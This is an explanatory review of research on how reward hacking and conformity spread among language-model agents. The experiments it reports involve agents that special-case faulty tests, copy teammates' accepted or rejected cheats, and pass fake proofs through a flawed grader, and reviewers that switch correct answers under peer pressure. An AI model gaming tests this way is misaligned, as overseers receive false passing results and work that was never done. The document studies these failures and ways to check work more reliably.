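An approval step checks one agent's action, but other agents may see that action and copy it even if it is rejected. Reward hacking could spread this way. An agent reward hacks when it gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, without doing the work the grading is meant to check. For example, a coding agent might write a program that returns the exact answer a test expects instead of calculating it.

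*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how such cheating spreads, each with its design and predictions written down beforehand. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with an agent counted once for each round it worked. About 80% of those agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

### A test that only a cheat can pass

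The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent that could not finish was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could report the problem or submit correct code, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

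In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, which meant that it rejected all correct work and accepted only cheats.

Working alone, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The main cause was that only the teams were told their code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid told agents working alone the same thing, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who weren't told this cheated in only 4 of 68. Anthropic's generator did better work when it knew the grading criteria in advance, but knowing the criteria can lead to cheating when they are wrong.

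### How much one example changes

Once a cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from live teams, so Vaid did not control who saw a cheat. Problems that are easy to cheat on would lead to more cheating and also give agents more examples of it to see.

Vaid's experiments avoided this difficulty by planting cheats in the record and giving different versions of it to agents working on the same problems. The table shows how often three models cheated.

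| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single example produced most of the effect. The sentence about acceptance probably explains why the 44% for gpt-5.6-luna is so high. For that model, the example itself roughly doubled the rate of cheating, a smaller effect than the difference between 7% alone and 94% in teams suggests.

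Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

An accepted cheat may spread because the label suggests permission, or because the code shows how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating even when there was no example to copy, which supports the first explanation. Two other results support the second. In one experiment, 81 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat, and 74 of 84 still did so after Vaid removed the labels. In another, with neither labels nor the sentence, 54 of 84 cheated.

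### Rejected but still copied

Vaid then tested whether rejecting a cheat stops others from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

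Rejection by the AI reviewer gave some protection, since 34% is far below the rates for accepted cheats, though still several times the 6% among team agents with an empty record and no sentence about acceptance. Vaid's conclusion that rejection offers little protection is therefore too strong for the AI reviewer. The label may not have worked better partly because the agents could run the visible tests themselves and see that the cheat passed.

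This reviewer caught more than 99% of the cheats, which is excellent by the usual measure. But a third of the next agents also produced cheats. Their work was wasted, and a reviewer would have to catch those cheats too. The break-even condition for checks omits this effect on later agents because it assumes that a check affects only the step it judges. A team therefore has to decide who can see rejected work as well as who can reject it.

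False alarms can also encourage cheating. When agents saw that six honest teammates had written correct code that failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, even though there was no cheat to copy. No agents cheated when the record was empty.

### New tasks and larger networks

Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Starting each task in a new context may remove much of the effect, though a summary that described the cheat as a useful technique could presumably bring it back.

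To test how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

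Much of the early cheating probably had a cause other than the planted cheat, such as seeing honest code fail, because at most six of the 191 ordinary agents in a network (about 3%) had the planted cheater as a neighbour. Neighbours may also have cheated for the same reasons, without copying one another. On a second problem, which a third of the agents worked on, no agent copied the cheat. The networks show that cheating can spread widely without any sign of approval, but they don't show how often it would.

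### Warnings, and remedies that remain untested

Warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 of 80 after one warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the cheat was labelled "accepted", 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The location of the warning also seems to matter, because a note in the record from an honest agent that had given up on the task made almost no difference.

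Agents at Google DeepMind raised similar objections without being asked to. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 Gemini agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. They had solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and the grader accepted fake proofs of the other 34 in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. About a quarter of the agents checked the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating, and warnings are of little use if the grader keeps accepting fake proofs.

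It is hard to tell from such incidents how much agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually willing to follow the suggestions posted there.

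Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance, but the experiments tested neither. The line about the audit shows only that news of a reversal reduces copying. Agents with the power to reverse decisions might also reverse good ones.

Vaid also did not test the most obvious remedy, removing rejected cheats from the shared record. Xie and colleagues' experiments with planted false claims give it some indirect support, since checking messages did almost nothing unless the program could also block them or send them back. But a harness that hid everything the gate rejected would have made matters worse in Vaid's teams, because it would have hidden every correct solution and left only the cheats. Agents also need to know about some failures to avoid repeating them. It might be safer to remove the code but keep a short explanation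 of why a reviewer rejected it, though this would need testing.

### Following the majority

Agents also copy one another's judgments when none of them is cheating. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

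For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents made their choices without seeing anyone else's. Another 16 groups of 720 agents each saw how many recommendations each song had received so far in their own group. Eight of these groups also saw the most recommended songs listed first. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of the recommendations when agents could see the counts (p) with its share when they could not (q). The Kullback–Leibler divergence adds up the differences over all songs:

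D = Σ p ln(p/q).

D is zero if the shares are the same. If two songs would each get half of the recommendations independently, but visible counts shift the split to 90% and 10%, D is about 0.37.

The models' divergence averaged about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when the agents saw only the counts, and four times when the list was also sorted. With sorted lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models. The human groups moved back towards independent preferences over time in 15 of 16 cases, but the models' groups did not consistently do so.

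The comparison with humans is rough because people in Music Lab listened to the music and could sample as many songs as they liked. Song recommendations also have no right answer, and an agent lost nothing by following the others. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with sorted lists. On simple tasks, herding may therefore decrease as models improve.

Questions with a right answer give a more direct test. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested four open models on questions the models had already answered correctly, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5-4B switched to their answer in 8% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 90%, while the other two models fell in between. A single scripted agent changed the answer in at most 10% of cases.

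Qwen3.5-4B resisted mainly because it could see its own earlier answer. With that answer hidden, it gave in 89% of the time instead of 8%. If a harness shows a reviewer the others' verdicts but not its own earlier one, the reviewer could therefore drop a correct objection.

Ni and Zou also looked at the models' internal activity. In many cases where a model had switched to Rome, they could still detect Spain, the country behind its original answer, although no one had mentioned it. The model could have worked out the country again from the question, so this doesn't prove that it still "believed" its first answer. But it is another reason not to treat a change of answer as evidence that the model found the others' answer convincing.

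*Herd Behavior* (2025) found that agents switched answers most often when they had little confidence in their own and saw the others as confident. Prompts meant to control this had minimal effect, so instructions may not help much. Bertalanič and Fortuna's *The Cost of Consensus* found that, on difficult benchmarks, discussion among copies of one model can produce worse results than leaving a single agent to correct itself.

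### When several approvals amount to one

Suppose that each reviewer wrongly approves a share e of faulty work. The second reviewer copies the first one's verdict with probability c and otherwise judges independently. The chance that both approve a faulty piece of work is then

e[c + (1 − c)e].

If each reviewer misses 10% of faulty work (e = 10%), two independent reviewers let 1% of it through. If the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict half the time, they let through 5.5%, and if it copies 90% of the time, 9.1%. In that last case, although the log shows two approvals, the second adds almost no protection.

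The simplest protection is to collect all the verdicts before any reviewer can see the others'. This prevents copying, but it does not make the reviewers' errors independent. Kohli's nine judges never saw one another's votes, yet all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to these shared errors.

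Reviewers can also agree because they all rely on the same evidence. In an experiment described in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of true statements that suggested a false conclusion. They accepted that conclusion more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed it. The paper suggests recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. In the heat pump workflow, this would show that the analyst, the writer and the reviewer had all taken the sales figure from the researcher's table, so their agreement was no evidence that the figure was right.

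*JuryProbe* (2026) describes a method that estimates when a panel of judges is likely to miss the same false claims, and has the riskiest approvals checked against evidence.
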